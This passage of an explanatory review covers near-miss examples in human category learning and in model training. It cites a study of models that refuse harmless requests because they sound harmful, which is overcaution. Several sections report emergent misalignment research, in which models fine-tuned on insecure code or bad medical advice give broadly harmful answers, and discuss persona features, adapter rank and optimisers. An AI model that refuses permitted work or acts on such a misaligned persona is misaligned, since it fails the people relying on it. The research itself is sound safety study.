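Interleaving also puts more time between examples of the same category, and longer gaps are known to improve memory. Carvalho and Goldstone's 2013 paper describes an experiment by Kang and Pashler that tested whether this extra time explains the benefit of interleaving. The experiment kept each artist's paintings together but inserted an unrelated task after each painting. The added time did not improve learning over ordinary blocking, but interleaving did. Birnbaum and colleagues later found that adding gaps to an interleaved sequence made it less effective, presumably because people had more time to forget one example before comparing it with the next. They also found that gaps improved a blocked sequence, so time may still play some part. These results favor showing the two halves of a near-miss pair close together.

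The order of study can also affect which incidental features people pick up. In *The sequence of study changes what is encoded during category learning*, Carvalho and Goldstone tested whether learners were sensitive to features that were common in a category but did not distinguish it from others. Learners were sensitive to these features after blocked study, but did not seem to be after interleaved study. For instance, if most of a painter's landscapes include a river, someone who studies them in a block may come to expect rivers, even though other painters' landscapes include them just as often. This matters for correlated concepts because learners should ignore these features when telling the concepts apart.

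### Can training separate two dimensions that people perceive as one?

The experiments so far measured whether people put things in the right category. Training might also change how people perceive the things themselves. People can easily judge an object's size while ignoring its colour, but they find it hard to judge a colour's brightness while ignoring its saturation (vividness). Psychologists call dimensions like brightness and saturation *integral*.

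Goldstone and Steyvers (2001), in *The sensitization and differentiation of dimensions during category learning*, created integral dimensions by blending photographs of faces in different proportions. Jones and Goldstone describe the central design in *The Structure of Integral Dimensions*. Sixteen faces form a circle on a flat map whose horizontal axis is one blend and whose vertical axis is another. A horizontal line splits the faces into two categories of eight, and people learn from feedback which faces belong to which category. Then a new line, turned by 45 or 90 degrees, splits the same 16 faces into new categories.

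People did better after the 90-degree turn than after the 45-degree turn, which suggests they hadn't merely memorised which faces go together. Memorising should have made the 45-degree turn easier, because it leaves 12 of the 16 faces on their old side of the line, while the 90-degree turn leaves only eight, which is no better than chance. Goldstone and Steyvers concluded that in learning to use one dimension, people had also learned to isolate the other, which they had been ignoring. After a 90-degree turn, the new task requires that ignored dimension. The advantage appeared only when the dimensions were highly integral and overlapping, so it seems to depend on people having to learn to separate them.

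#### When the dimensions are correlated

The two dimensions are uncorrelated in the circular arrangement, and Jones and Goldstone asked what people learn when the dimensions are correlated. They trained 63 students on colour patches that varied in brightness and saturation and formed an ellipse on the map. In an ellipse, the dimension at right angles to the trained one can be correlated with it, while a dimension at some other angle is not. The students then learned new categories based on one of these dimensions.

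| Dimension needed in the new task | Angle to the trained dimension | Correlation during training | Correct in the new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perpendicular | 90° | 0.45 | 81.3% |
| Uncorrelated | 60° | 0 | 74.6% |
| Control | 60° | 0.71 | 81.3% |

The perpendicular dimension had been correlated with the trained dimension throughout, yet students did better with it than with the uncorrelated one. Jones and Goldstone infer that people's perception of colour already has a structure in which some directions are at right angles, and that training draws on this structure more than on the statistics of the examples. Two further experiments, one using faces, supported this conclusion.

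The control result complicates this account, because students did just as well with a dimension that was neither perpendicular nor uncorrelated. It was the direction in which the training colours varied most, and Jones and Goldstone suggest that people also learn the main direction of variation just by looking, regardless of the categories. A moderate correlation did not prevent people from separating the dimensions, but the experiment doesn't show what would happen with a perfect correlation, or with concepts for which perception doesn't already determine which dimensions are perpendicular.

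Better performance on a later task is also only indirect evidence about perception. In *Categorical Perception Effects Induced by Category Learning*, Livingston, Andrews and Harnad (1998) tested whether learning to categorise things changed how similar they seemed. They found no change when the items varied along one dimension. When the items varied along two dimensions, or were pictures of real objects, members of the same category came to seem more alike, but members of different categories did not seem more different. People can evidently learn to tell two categories apart without perceiving them as more different than before.

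### When the difference is too small to notice

The best-known case in which a minimal difference fails to help learners involves infants. Stager and Werker (1997) repeatedly showed 14-month-olds an object while playing a made-up word, "bih" or "dih". When the experimenters later switched the words, the infants did not look any longer, which suggests they had not noticed. They did notice a switch between "lif" and "neem", which sound quite different. They also noticed the change from "bih" to "dih" when they were looking at a checkerboard pattern instead of an object that the word might name. So the infants could hear the difference but did not use it while learning words, perhaps because linking a sound to an object took up most of their attention.

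Thiessen (2007) found that 15-month-olds could tell a similar pair, "daw" and "taw", apart if they had also heard the two sounds in distinct words, "dawbow" and "tawgoo". Hearing "dawgoo" and "tawgoo", which differ only in the first sound, did not help. This conflicts with the theory of near misses described in the previous section, which predicts that the minimal pair, "dawgoo" and "tawgoo", should be more informative. The endings "bow" and "goo" add a second difference that always accompanies the first, the kind of correlation that near misses are meant to break. In this study, the added difference seems to have drawn the infants' attention to a contrast they would otherwise have neglected.

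Speech therapists face a related choice about how much the words in a practice pair should differ. A child who says "tea" for "key" may practise that pair, whose first sounds differ only in where the tongue meets the roof of the mouth. Gierut (1990) compared this approach with pairs such as "chain" and "main", whose first sounds differ in many ways. With the bigger contrasts, the children improved more on the sounds they practised and picked up more sounds they had not practised. The study had only three children, so it can't settle which approach is better in general. In both kinds of pair, the words differ in a single sound, so whether "chain" and "main" count as a minimal pair depends on whether one counts sounds or the features that make them up.

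Adults can miss small differences too. In Carvalho and Goldstone's 2013 experiment, 15 of the 44 students who studied the similar blobs did no better than chance during practice in at least one of the two orders. None of the 32 who studied the dissimilar blobs did this badly. In the 2014 study, the figures were 24 of 94 and 3 of 84. Both analyses excluded these students, so the reported advantage of interleaving similar categories applies to people who found the difference and may not hold for the quarter to a third who did not.

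A small difference is most useful to learners who can already perceive it and have attention to spare. Other learners may first need a larger contrast or a more distinctive setting, even if it temporarily ties the concept to something irrelevant. The infants in Thiessen's study heard the two sounds in quite different words before they had to tell "daw" from "taw".

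## Why does training on one concept spread to another?

Training on one concept changes a model's behaviour on another because the model uses many of the same weights for both. Each training step adjusts the weights to improve one answer, which also changes other answers that depend on those weights. The size of this change depends on how similarly the model processes the two inputs, which may not match how similar they seem to a person.

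### How one training step changes other answers

Suppose a model gives each input *x* a single score, *f*(*x*). The gradient of that score, ∇*f*(*x*), lists how fast the score would change as each weight increased. After one training step on *x*, the score on another input *x*′ changes by about

Δ*f*(*x*′) ≈ −η · *g* · *K*(*x*′, *x*), where *K*(*x*′, *x*) = ∇*f*(*x*′) · ∇*f*(*x*).

- η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step.
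- *g* is the slope of the loss at *x*. For the squared loss ½(*f*(*x*) − *y*)², it equals the score minus its target *y*, so it is negative when the score is too low.
- *K* is the gradient similarity, the dot product of the two gradients. It is large when both scores depend on the same weights in the same way, and zero when the gradients are at right angles.

The formula follows from the gradient descent update, which changes the weights by −η · *g* · ∇*f*(*x*). The dot product of that change with ∇*f*(*x*′) approximates the change in the other score. The error is of order η², so the approximation is good for small steps.

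A language model outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), so it needs a longer version. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, write it as

Δ log π(*x*′) ≈ −η · *A*(*x*′) · *K*(*x*′, *x*) · *G*(*x*, *y*).

Here π(*x*′) is the list of probabilities and *G* is the gap between the predicted probabilities and the right answer. *K* is now a matrix of gradient similarities, and *A* converts changes in the model's raw scores into changes in log probability. In Ren and Sutherland's example with handwritten digits, training on an image of a 4 also raises the probability of "4" for images of a 9 that resemble it, but hardly affects images of dissimilar digits. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies the same formula to models that refuse harmless requests because the requests sound harmful.

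The formula covers one step, but fine-tuning takes many, and the gradients change along the way. Ren and Sutherland assume that the relative influence of one example on others stays fairly stable. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) supports this assumption for language models. During fine-tuning, the matrix of gradient similarities changed in magnitude but kept almost the same direction. Its cosine similarity to the starting matrix could exceed 0.99.

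### A two-feature example

Suppose a model scores how unacceptable an answer is using two features, whether the code is insecure (*x*₁) and whether the intent is malicious (*x*₂). Its score is *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂. The gradient of this score with respect to the weights is the input (*x*₁, *x*₂), so *K* is the dot product of two inputs.

Both weights start at zero. The model trains on one example, insecure code with malicious intent, which is represented as (1,1) and has a target of 1. The similarity of (1,1) to itself is 2, and its similarity to the teacher's harmless request, (1,0), is 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step therefore raises the training example's score by 0.2 and the teacher's request's score by 0.1.

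Any two weights that add up to 1 fit the training example. Gradient descent ends at (0.5, 0.5), because every step changes both weights equally. This is also the solution with the smallest norm (vector length), 0.71, compared with 1 for the correct solution, (0, 1). The teacher's request now scores 0.5, although the model never trained on it.

| Training examples | Final weights | Score for (1,1) | Score for (1,0) | Score for (0,1) |
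|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) with target 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The same, plus (0,0) with target 0 | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The same as the first row, plus (1,0) with target 0 | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Adding the near miss (1,0) removes the spillover. It also raises the score of malicious intent without insecure code, (0,1), from 0.5 to 1, because the second weight alone must now produce the full score of (1,1). Adding an ordinary harmless example, (0,0), changes nothing, since its score is already 0.

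But the order of training matters. If the model first learns (1,1) and then trains only on the near miss, *w*₁ falls to 0 while *w*₂ stays at 0.5, so the score for (1,1) drops to 0.5. The two examples have similar gradients, so correcting one also changes the score for the other. Training on both together avoids this. If the model currently scores both at 0.5, their errors are equal and opposite, so the updates to the shared feature cancel and only the weight on malicious intent changes.

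The gradient account therefore predicts that near misses will reduce spillover more than unrelated harmless examples do, as long as the model trains on them alongside the original examples. But this toy model starts with a separate weight for each concept, and a language model may not.

### Does gradient similarity predict spillover in language models?

In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) tested whether insecure code and general malice have similar gradients. They took two models that other researchers had fine-tuned on insecure code and collected the models' harmful answers to questions unrelated to coding. They compared the gradients of those answers with the gradients of 6,000 insecure coding examples and 6,000 closely matched secure ones. When they picked one insecure and one secure example at random, the insecure example's gradient was more similar to those of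 the harmful answers 60.4% of the time in a Qwen model and 86.5% of the time in a Mistral model, compared with 50% expected by chance.

The formula predicts this pattern, though the link is weak in Qwen. Both figures also come from models that had already become misaligned, so the training itself may have produced some of the similarity.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, compared activations before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning shifted the activations for training prompts and for unrelated test prompts in similar directions. The shifts tended to be more alike when the activations for the two kinds of prompt had overlapped more in the original model, at least when measured at the last token of the prompt.

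How far training spreads may have little to do with whether examples share a subject. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on harmful answers for one task in one subject, such as tutoring. Misalignment carried over strongly to other subjects when the task stayed the same, but dropped sharply when the task changed, even between similar subjects. A near miss that keeps the subject of a harmful example but changes the task might therefore be less similar to that example, for the model, than it seems.

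Similar concepts can also interfere with each other. In *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on facts about invented concepts, which were based on real ones but had made-up names. They taught each concept alongside the 100 most related, 100 moderately related or 100 least related concepts, then measured the probability the model gave to the right answer.

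| Model | Most related | Moderately related | Least related |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.575 | 0.672 | 0.759 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 0.754 | 0.811 | 0.877 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.781 | 0.846 | 0.889 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.807 | 0.828 | 0.881 |

All four models learned a concept less well when trained on closely related ones at the same time, even when the related concepts had no words in common. The parts of the network that handled related concepts also overlapped more. This suggests that a model may need more training to learn near misses and the original examples together than to learn two unrelated lessons. The experiment tested factual recall, though, so it doesn't show how much near misses would slow the learning of a behaviour.

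### Why models learn the broad lesson

Gradient similarity explains why spillover begins, but further training could in principle remove that spillover. For example, a model trained on bad medical advice could learn to give bad advice only about medicine. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2025) investigates why models usually learn something broader.

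Researchers fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. It then gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. To confine the effect to medicine, they had to add a KL penalty, which discouraged changes to the model's output probabilities on non-medical questions. With the penalty, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. So the model could learn to give bad advice only about medicine, but ordinary fine-tuning also made it misaligned on general questions.

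Soligo and colleagues compared narrow and general solutions in three forms: a rank-1 LoRA adapter, a rank-32 adapter, and a single vector added to the model's activations. They made three comparisons:

- **Loss and norm.** They scaled each solution up and down and measured its loss on the bad medical advice. The general solution reached a lower loss, and usually did so at a smaller norm.
- **Robustness to noise.** They replaced the learned weights *x* with √(1 − ε²)*x* + ε*y*, where *y* is random noise at right angles to *x*. At every noise level ε, the loss rose more for the narrow solution.
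- **Removing the penalty.** When they took a narrow solution and continued training without the KL penalty, it turned back into the general one.

At a given norm, the general solution also had a larger effect on the model's predictions for ordinary pre-training text. Soligo and colleagues say that their measures lack a strong theoretical basis and that they have not tested whether the measures can predict how a new model will generalise.

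It may seem odd that the general solution does better on purely medical data. One hypothesis is that the narrow solution needs a kind of gate, "give bad advice only if the question is medical", and that an imperfect gate is costly. The training loss on a token is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, so a few confident mistakes can outweigh many small improvements. Here is an example with made-up probabilities, in which the gate misses 5 medical questions out of 100:

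| Rule | Probability of the bad answer when the gate works | Probability when it fails | Average probability | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always give bad advice | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| Give bad advice only if the question is medical | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.24 |

The gated rule gives the bad answers a higher average probability, yet its loss is more than twice as high. Language models are very good at recognising medical questions, but even slight uncertainty can raise the loss. A question about jaw pain might be medical or dental, and a model that is only 95% sure has to split its probability between good and bad answers, while a model that always gives bad advice does not.

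Near misses should reverse this advantage, because they penalise the "always" rule, which has no gate. Suppose one training example in ten is a non-medical question with a good answer. The "always" rule gives that answer a probability of at most 0.10, so its average loss rises to about 0.33. The gated rule's loss stays at 0.24 if its gate is equally reliable on the new questions. The gate is likely to be less reliable on near misses that are closer to medicine, so the hardest ones may at first favour the "always" rule.

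However, this arithmetic can't be the whole explanation. In Soligo and colleagues' experiments, mixing good advice from other fields into the data penalised the "always" rule in this way, but it did not keep the misalignment narrow. A model could fit this mixed data by making exceptions for those fields and still give misaligned answers to other kinds of question.

### Is there a shared "persona"?

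The broad solution would be especially easy to learn if the model already had a single internal pattern for bad behaviour. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports evidence of such a pattern in GPT-4o. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They looked for features that became more active after training on incorrect answers. One stood out, which they named the "misaligned persona" feature. The texts that activated it most were quotations from morally questionable characters, such as war criminals and fictional villains.

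Adding this feature's direction to the original model's activations produced misaligned answers. Subtracting it from the activations of misaligned models removed almost all of the misalignment caused by training on insecure code, but less of that caused by training on bad legal information. The full paper, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), adds that the feature can help predict whether a model will become misaligned.

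Models trained on different harmful data also seem to use similar directions. Soligo and colleagues averaged a model's activations over misaligned answers and subtracted the average over aligned ones. The resulting vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.8 across models trained on different harmful datasets, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. To test whether such a direction affects behaviour, *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* took one found in a model trained on bad medical advice and removed it from a model trained on dangerous sports advice. This cut the second model's misaligned answers from 20.2% to 4.5%. *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behaviour* found similar overlap in the changes to the models' weights.

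Other results suggest that a single direction is too simple a picture:

- The vector learned by a single rank-1 adapter also caused misalignment, but its cosine similarity with the shared direction was only 0.04, according to *Convergent Linear Representations*. The two had more similar effects in later layers, where the similarity of the changes they caused reached 0.42.
- In a model with nine small adapters, the same work found six that seemed to produce general misalignment and two that were specific to medicine. The model had apparently learned some of the narrow lesson along with the broad one.
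- OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* found features that could restore good behaviour but had little power to cause bad behaviour. Misalignment may therefore involve losing protective features as well as gaining a harmful one.
- Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured eight kinds of misaligned behaviour in 8 models fine-tuned on 13 datasets. Models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways.

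Some apparent changes of persona may also come from superficial features of the data. OpenAI brought a model misaligned by insecure code back to 0% misalignment with just 120 examples of secure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found similarly fast recovery, but traced it largely to differences in the length of the training answers. Near-miss examples also need to be checked for superficial differences like this.

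If fine-tuning spreads harm by strengthening a persona, near misses should help when they make that persona worse at predicting the training answers. The teacher's request does this because an honest assistant would also write the insecure code. But any harmful examples left in the data would still reinforce the persona. The model could then learn to activate it only on prompts like those examples, so the misalignment wouldn't show on other prompts.

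### Adapter size and optimiser

Training on the same data can affect other concepts more or less depending on how a developer trains the model. Cundy (2025), in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, proposed that a small LoRA adapter has too little capacity to learn a new skill such as writing insecure code, so it strengthens an existing persona that would write such code. He fine-tuned a Qwen coding model at 18 LoRA ranks from 2 to 512. Performance on the insecure code improved steadily with rank, but misalignment peaked at around rank 50 and was lower at smaller and larger ranks. The evidence is weak, since only about 2% of answers were misaligned and most of the effect came from two questions. Some misalignment also remained at high ranks, so limited capacity can't be the only cause.

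In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) trained a general-purpose 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same insecure code with two methods, small low-rank adapters and full fine-tuning, which changes every weight. With the adapters, the model gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time, and its activations moved towards a persona direction. With full fine-tuning, it gave misaligned answers 0.3% of the time, and its activations moved slightly away from that direction. Drake and Eberstadt argue that the persona is a shortcut that lowers the loss, and that a method with enough capacity can lower the loss without it.

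Capacity did not stop misalignment from spreading with every dataset, though. Training on bad medical advice still produced misalignment in more than a fifth of answers under full fine-tuning. Steering the model away from the persona during that training raised misalignment from about 24% to about 50%. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that the persona was only part of the solution the model learned in this case, so blocking it did not prevent the harm. Their results cover one family of models, and some come from a single training run.

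The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, may matter even more. In 2026 a researcher posting as Jason, working with Patrick Leask and Lev McKinney, compared four optimisers across four sizes of Qwen3 model and four harmful datasets. Misalignment rates differed sevenfold between optimisers. Muon preserved good behaviour best and Lion worst. The optimisers still differed between models with the same training loss. Model size made little difference above one billion parameters.

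The number of directions each optimiser uses seems to be part of the reason. Adam and Lion concentrated their changes to the adapter in a few directions, while Muon spread them almost evenly. When models were trained on insecure code with Adam, adding a penalty that encouraged more even changes removed all measured misalignment and barely affected the training loss. The explanation fails for plain stochastic gradient descent, which had the most concentrated changes and did worse with the penalty. However, the models trained with it had also learned the training data much less well.

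Zhang and colleagues had less success when they varied only the learning-rate schedule. When they trained one model on risky financial advice, they found no schedule that gave much better general behaviour at the same or lower training loss. In most of their experiments across datasets, misalignment rose as training loss fell. Changing the optimiser seems to let training reach solutions that it doesn't reach when only the schedule changes.

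If training favours the broad lesson because it needs fewer directions, near misses should work best when the adapter has enough capacity to represent the distinction they teach. A very small adapter might fit them poorly, or fit them at the expense of the original task. Comparisons of near misses with other harmless data should keep the rank, optimiser and final training loss the same, because each can change the amount of spillover on its own.

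## Do near-miss pairs stop classifiers from relying on the wrong cue?

Near-miss pairs can stop a classifier from relying on a particular wrong cue, and the effect is clearest on new examples that people have edited in the same way as the training data. On other text and images, some classifiers improve, but others do no better than classifiers trained on ordinary data or learn to treat every small change as a change of meaning.

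### Edited film reviews

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid people online to make positive film reviews negative and negative ones positive. The editors had to keep each review coherent and change nothing unnecessary. One editor changed the description of a scene from "worst ever" to "wildest ever" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. Others put words like "realistic" in quotation marks to make the praise sarcastic. Each edit took about five minutes and cost 65 cents.

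Kaushik and colleagues then compared two training sets of about 3,400 reviews. One contained only original reviews, and the other 1,707 originals with an edited copy of each. They tested five kinds of model on original and edited reviews, and on Amazon reviews, tweets and Yelp reviews. The table shows the accuracy of BERT and of a simple model that gives each word a fixed weight.

| Model | Training reviews | Original | Edited | Amazon | Twitter | Yelp |
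|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word weights | Originals only | 85.1% | 54.3% | 74.7% | 61.2% | 81.8% |
| Word weights | Originals and edits | 83.7% | 87.3% | 77.1% | 66.5% | 87.6% |
| BERT | Originals only | 90.2% | 86.1% | 80.0% | 79.3% | 85.3% |
| BERT | Originals and edits | 88.5% | 95.1% | 85.1% | 82.9% | 89.4% |

Models trained on a mix of original and edited reviews scored a point or two lower on ordinary film reviews than models trained on the originals alone, but they did better in 14 of 15 comparisons across five models and three outside sources. The reason can be seen in the simple model, which treated "romantic" as a sign of a good review and "horror" as a sign of a bad one when it was trained on the originals alone. Editors had no reason to change these words, so each appears equally often with both labels in the mixed set.

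The same work covered natural language inference, in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither. Answering should require the premise, but a network that saw only the hypotheses in SNLI, the set of sentence pairs described earlier, got 69% right because the people who wrote the hypotheses had left clues in their wording. The edits removed most of these clues, so the same network got only 44% right when trained on the originals and edits together, compared with 35% for always giving the most common answer.

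BERT could learn to tell edited reviews from originals 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so the edits had also introduced a detectable cue. A model could therefore learn one rule for edited text and another for ordinary text, although the gains on Amazon, Twitter and Yelp data suggest this was not the main effect.

### Contrast sets

The same pool of editors, following the same instructions, produced the edited reviews in both that test and the training data, so high accuracy shows that the model does well on cases like those it trained on. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) proposed a more independent test in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. They asked the researchers who know a data set best to edit its test examples by hand, usually in ways that change the right answer. An original and its edited versions form a *contrast set*. They did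 this for ten data sets and tested models that had trained only on the original data. They deliberately made no contrast sets for training, because training on them could have taught the models new shortcuts.

The main measure for contrast sets is *consistency*, the share of sets in which a model gets every version right, including the original. On pairs with two possible answers, a model that gives the same answer before and after every edit scores 50% on accuracy but zero on consistency.

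| Task | Original test | Edited examples | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging film reviews | 93.8% | 84.2% | 77.8% |
| Answering yes-or-no questions about a passage | 86.1% | 71.1% | 59.0% |
| Checking a sentence against two photographs | 76.4% | 61.1% | 30.1% |
| Working out what a phrase such as "with …" modifies | 64.7% | 46.0% | 17.3% |

The last row involves sentences like "They demanded talks with local US commanders", where the final phrase describes the talks. If the sentence ends "with great urgency" instead, the phrase describes the demanding. The model nearly always gave both versions the same structure. It had apparently learned whether "demanded" or "talks" tends to go with "with", and made little use of the words that followed.

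People scored 94.3% on original film reviews and 93.9% on edited ones, so the edited examples were not simply harder, though on one reading task people's scores fell by nearly seven points. For most of the data sets, each edit took one to three minutes, so a thousand examples took about a week of work. Contrast sets can reveal failures, but Gardner and colleagues point out that a model that passes may still be wrong about nearby examples that nobody wrote.

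### Are edits better than more ordinary data?

Kaushik and colleagues tested their film-review models on text from other sources, but not their inference models. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, ran the missing test. They trained RoBERTa, a stronger relative of BERT, on three sets of sentence pairs:

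- 1,700 original pairs
- the same 1,700 pairs with 6,600 edited versions
- 8,300 ordinary pairs from SNLI.

Huang and colleagues then tested the models on MNLI, an inference data set with premises from ten other sources. Adding the edits to the 1,700 originals helped, but that model did no better than the one trained on 8,300 ordinary pairs. Editing an example takes a person about as long as writing a new one, so they saw no obvious value in paying for edits as training data.

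One reason may be that edited copies repeat most of the original text. The set with edits contained 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set of the same size. A model can learn a lot about one difference from a near miss, but a new example may contain words and situations it has never seen.

The model trained with edits did worse on one diagnostic test than either of the others, including the one trained on just the 1,700 originals. The test adds "and false is not true" to each hypothesis, which leaves the right answer unchanged. Huang and colleagues suspected that the edits had strengthened an existing link between words like "not" and contradiction.

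### When edits teach a model to ignore useful features

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, proposed an explanation for these mixed results. Suppose the premise is that a lady is standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. It follows that the two children near the lady are eating something. An editor creates a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking". The verb is the only difference between two examples with opposite labels, so a model trained on this pair may check only the verb. A model that does this will miss the contradiction created by changing "two" to "three".

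Edits cause this problem in the same way that they help, by training the model not to rely on words that editors leave alone. That is useful for "horror" in a film review but not for "two" in this example. The edited pairs don't show whether an unedited feature is a misleading cue or a useful one that nobody happened to edit.

Joshi and He formalised this with a linear model. The table applies their set-up to an invented case with four useful features and one misleading cue. Each useful feature averages 0.5 in one class and −0.5 in the other, the misleading cue averages 1 and −1, and all five have noise with a standard deviation of 1. At test time the misleading cue is only noise.

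| Training data | Weights on the useful features | Weight on the misleading cue | Accuracy at test time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 0.17 each | 0.33 | 76% |
| Originals, and copies with all four useful features edited | 0.25 each | 0 | 84% |
| Originals, and copies with one useful feature edited | 0.40 on that feature, 0 on the others | 0 | 69% |

Both kinds of edit stop the classifier from using the misleading cue at all. But when editors change only one useful feature, the classifier also stops using the other three and performs worse than one trained without edits. Joshi and He proved that this happens in their mathematical model whenever the edited features carry too little of the useful signal.

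#### Testing different kinds of edit

To see whether real models behave this way, they took the edits collected by Kaushik and colleagues and sorted them by what the editor had changed. They trained RoBERTa on 700 original pairs and 700 copies with a single kind of edit, then tested it on several kinds. For comparison, they trained it separately on 1,400 ordinary pairs.

| Training data | Test: word replaced | Test: words inserted | Test: number changed | Test: negation changed |
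|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.2% | 74.9% | 74.4% | 69.3% |
| Word replaced | 79.7% | 68.6% | 69.9% | 66.0% |
| Words inserted | 67.8% | 79.3% | 66.3% | 55.0% |
| Phrase replaced | 77.1% | 76.4% | 71.3% | 66.8% |

Training on either replaced words or inserted words improved accuracy on edits of the same kind but lowered it on the other kinds shown here. Training on replaced phrases generalized better, probably because that category is broad enough to include many of the other changes.

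The pattern was weaker for questions about passages, where training on replaced words improved accuracy on all five kinds of edit tested. On changed numbers, for example, accuracy rose from 61.0% to 70.8%. Only 683 of the 9,427 training examples were edits, so the model could still learn from the ordinary examples about features that the editors had left alone. This may be a reason to mix near misses into a larger set of ordinary data instead of training mostly on pairs.

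With the total fixed at 1,400 inference examples, accuracy on MNLI also rose as Joshi and He included more kinds of edit. Adding more edits of the usual kinds helped less. Edited data beat ordinary data only below about 2,000 examples, presumably because editors kept making the same few kinds of change. Better pre-training also reduced the benefit. BERT scored about the same on MNLI with edits (60.2%) as without (59.7%), while RoBERTa scored lower with edits (70.0%) than without (73.8%).

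Although the editors broke some correlations, they strengthened the one between negation words and contradiction. Huang and colleagues had suspected this, and Joshi and He confirmed it. Contradictions were already the most common type among hypotheses with a negation word, and editing made them even more common. On MNLI examples that contain a negation word but no contradiction, models trained with edits got 55.7% right, compared with 63.3% for models trained on ordinary pairs.

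Insecure code could pose the same problem. If every near miss changes only the user's stated purpose, a model might learn to judge malice by the purpose alone and overlook whether the assistant hides the flaw. That would be less likely if other near misses changed whether the assistant discloses the flaw, how severe it is or who will run the code.

In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) used a language model to reverse the sentiment of a text with looser rewrites, which vary the wording more than minimal edits do. In some settings, training on these rewrites worked better than training on edits by people. This suggests that, at least for sentiment, varied examples can help more than perfectly isolating one difference.

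### How a contrastive loss uses near misses

In the experiments so far, near misses were extra labelled examples. Contrastive learning uses them to shape the model's representations directly. Its most common loss, InfoNCE, compares an example with one *positive*, such as another crop of the same photograph, and several negatives:

*L* = −log [ exp(*s*₊/τ) / (exp(*s*₊/τ) + Σ exp(*s*ᵢ/τ)) ]

Here *s*₊ is the similarity of the example's vector to the positive's vector, and *s*ᵢ is its similarity to the *i*th negative's vector. The temperature τ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the most similar negatives.

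Suppose the positive has a similarity of 0.8, the three negatives have similarities of 0.7, 0.1 and 0, and τ is 0.1. The exponentials are then about 2,981, 1,097, 2.7 and 1. The positive accounts for 2,981 of the 4,081 total, or 73%, so the loss is −log 0.73 = 0.31.

Training reduces the loss by pushing the negatives away. The strength of the push on each one is *p*ᵢ/τ, where *p*ᵢ is its share of the same total. *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss* (2020) points out that this push grows exponentially with similarity, and that the pushes on all the negatives add up to the pull on the positive. In the example, they divide as follows:

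| Similarity of the negative | Share of the push when τ = 0.1 | Share of the push when τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 99.7% | 49% |
| 0.1 | 0.2% | 27% |
| 0 | 0.1% | 24% |

When a contrastive loss uses a low temperature, a single hard negative supplies nearly all of the training signal. Randomly chosen negatives soon become easy and stop contributing, which is the main reason to look for hard ones. In *Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples*, Robinson, Chuang and colleagues (2020) developed a way to sample harder negatives without labels, which improved performance on downstream tasks with several types of data.

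#### Why the loss can discard features

A model can reach a low loss without representing everything important. Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, considered data with several independent, evenly distributed features and an unlimited number of negatives. They proved that for any one feature, some models with the lowest possible loss represent it and others discard it. A model can discard a feature without increasing the loss if the remaining features are enough to tell the examples apart.

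They also proved that if an example, its positive and all its negatives share the same value of some feature, every model that minimises the loss discards that feature. This applies directly to near misses. For instance, if a developer contrasted malicious insecure code only with harmless insecure code, the model would have to represent the malice, but the loss would push it to stop representing that the code is insecure.

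An experiment showed a milder form of this trade-off. The images varied in colour, shape and texture, with ten possible values of each, and the researchers tested how well a simple classifier could read each feature from the model's representation. With easy negatives, the model represented colour well but shape and texture badly, and harder negatives improved shape and texture but made colour worse. Across 33 models, those with lower loss tended to represent colour better but shape and texture worse.

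Robinson and colleagues changed the vectors during training to remove whatever the model was currently using to tell examples apart. The model then had to solve both the original task and the altered one. This reduced the loss of features and improved results on photographs and medical images. Mixing near misses with ordinary negatives should work similarly, because the ordinary negatives still differ in the features that the near misses share.

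### Matching images with captions

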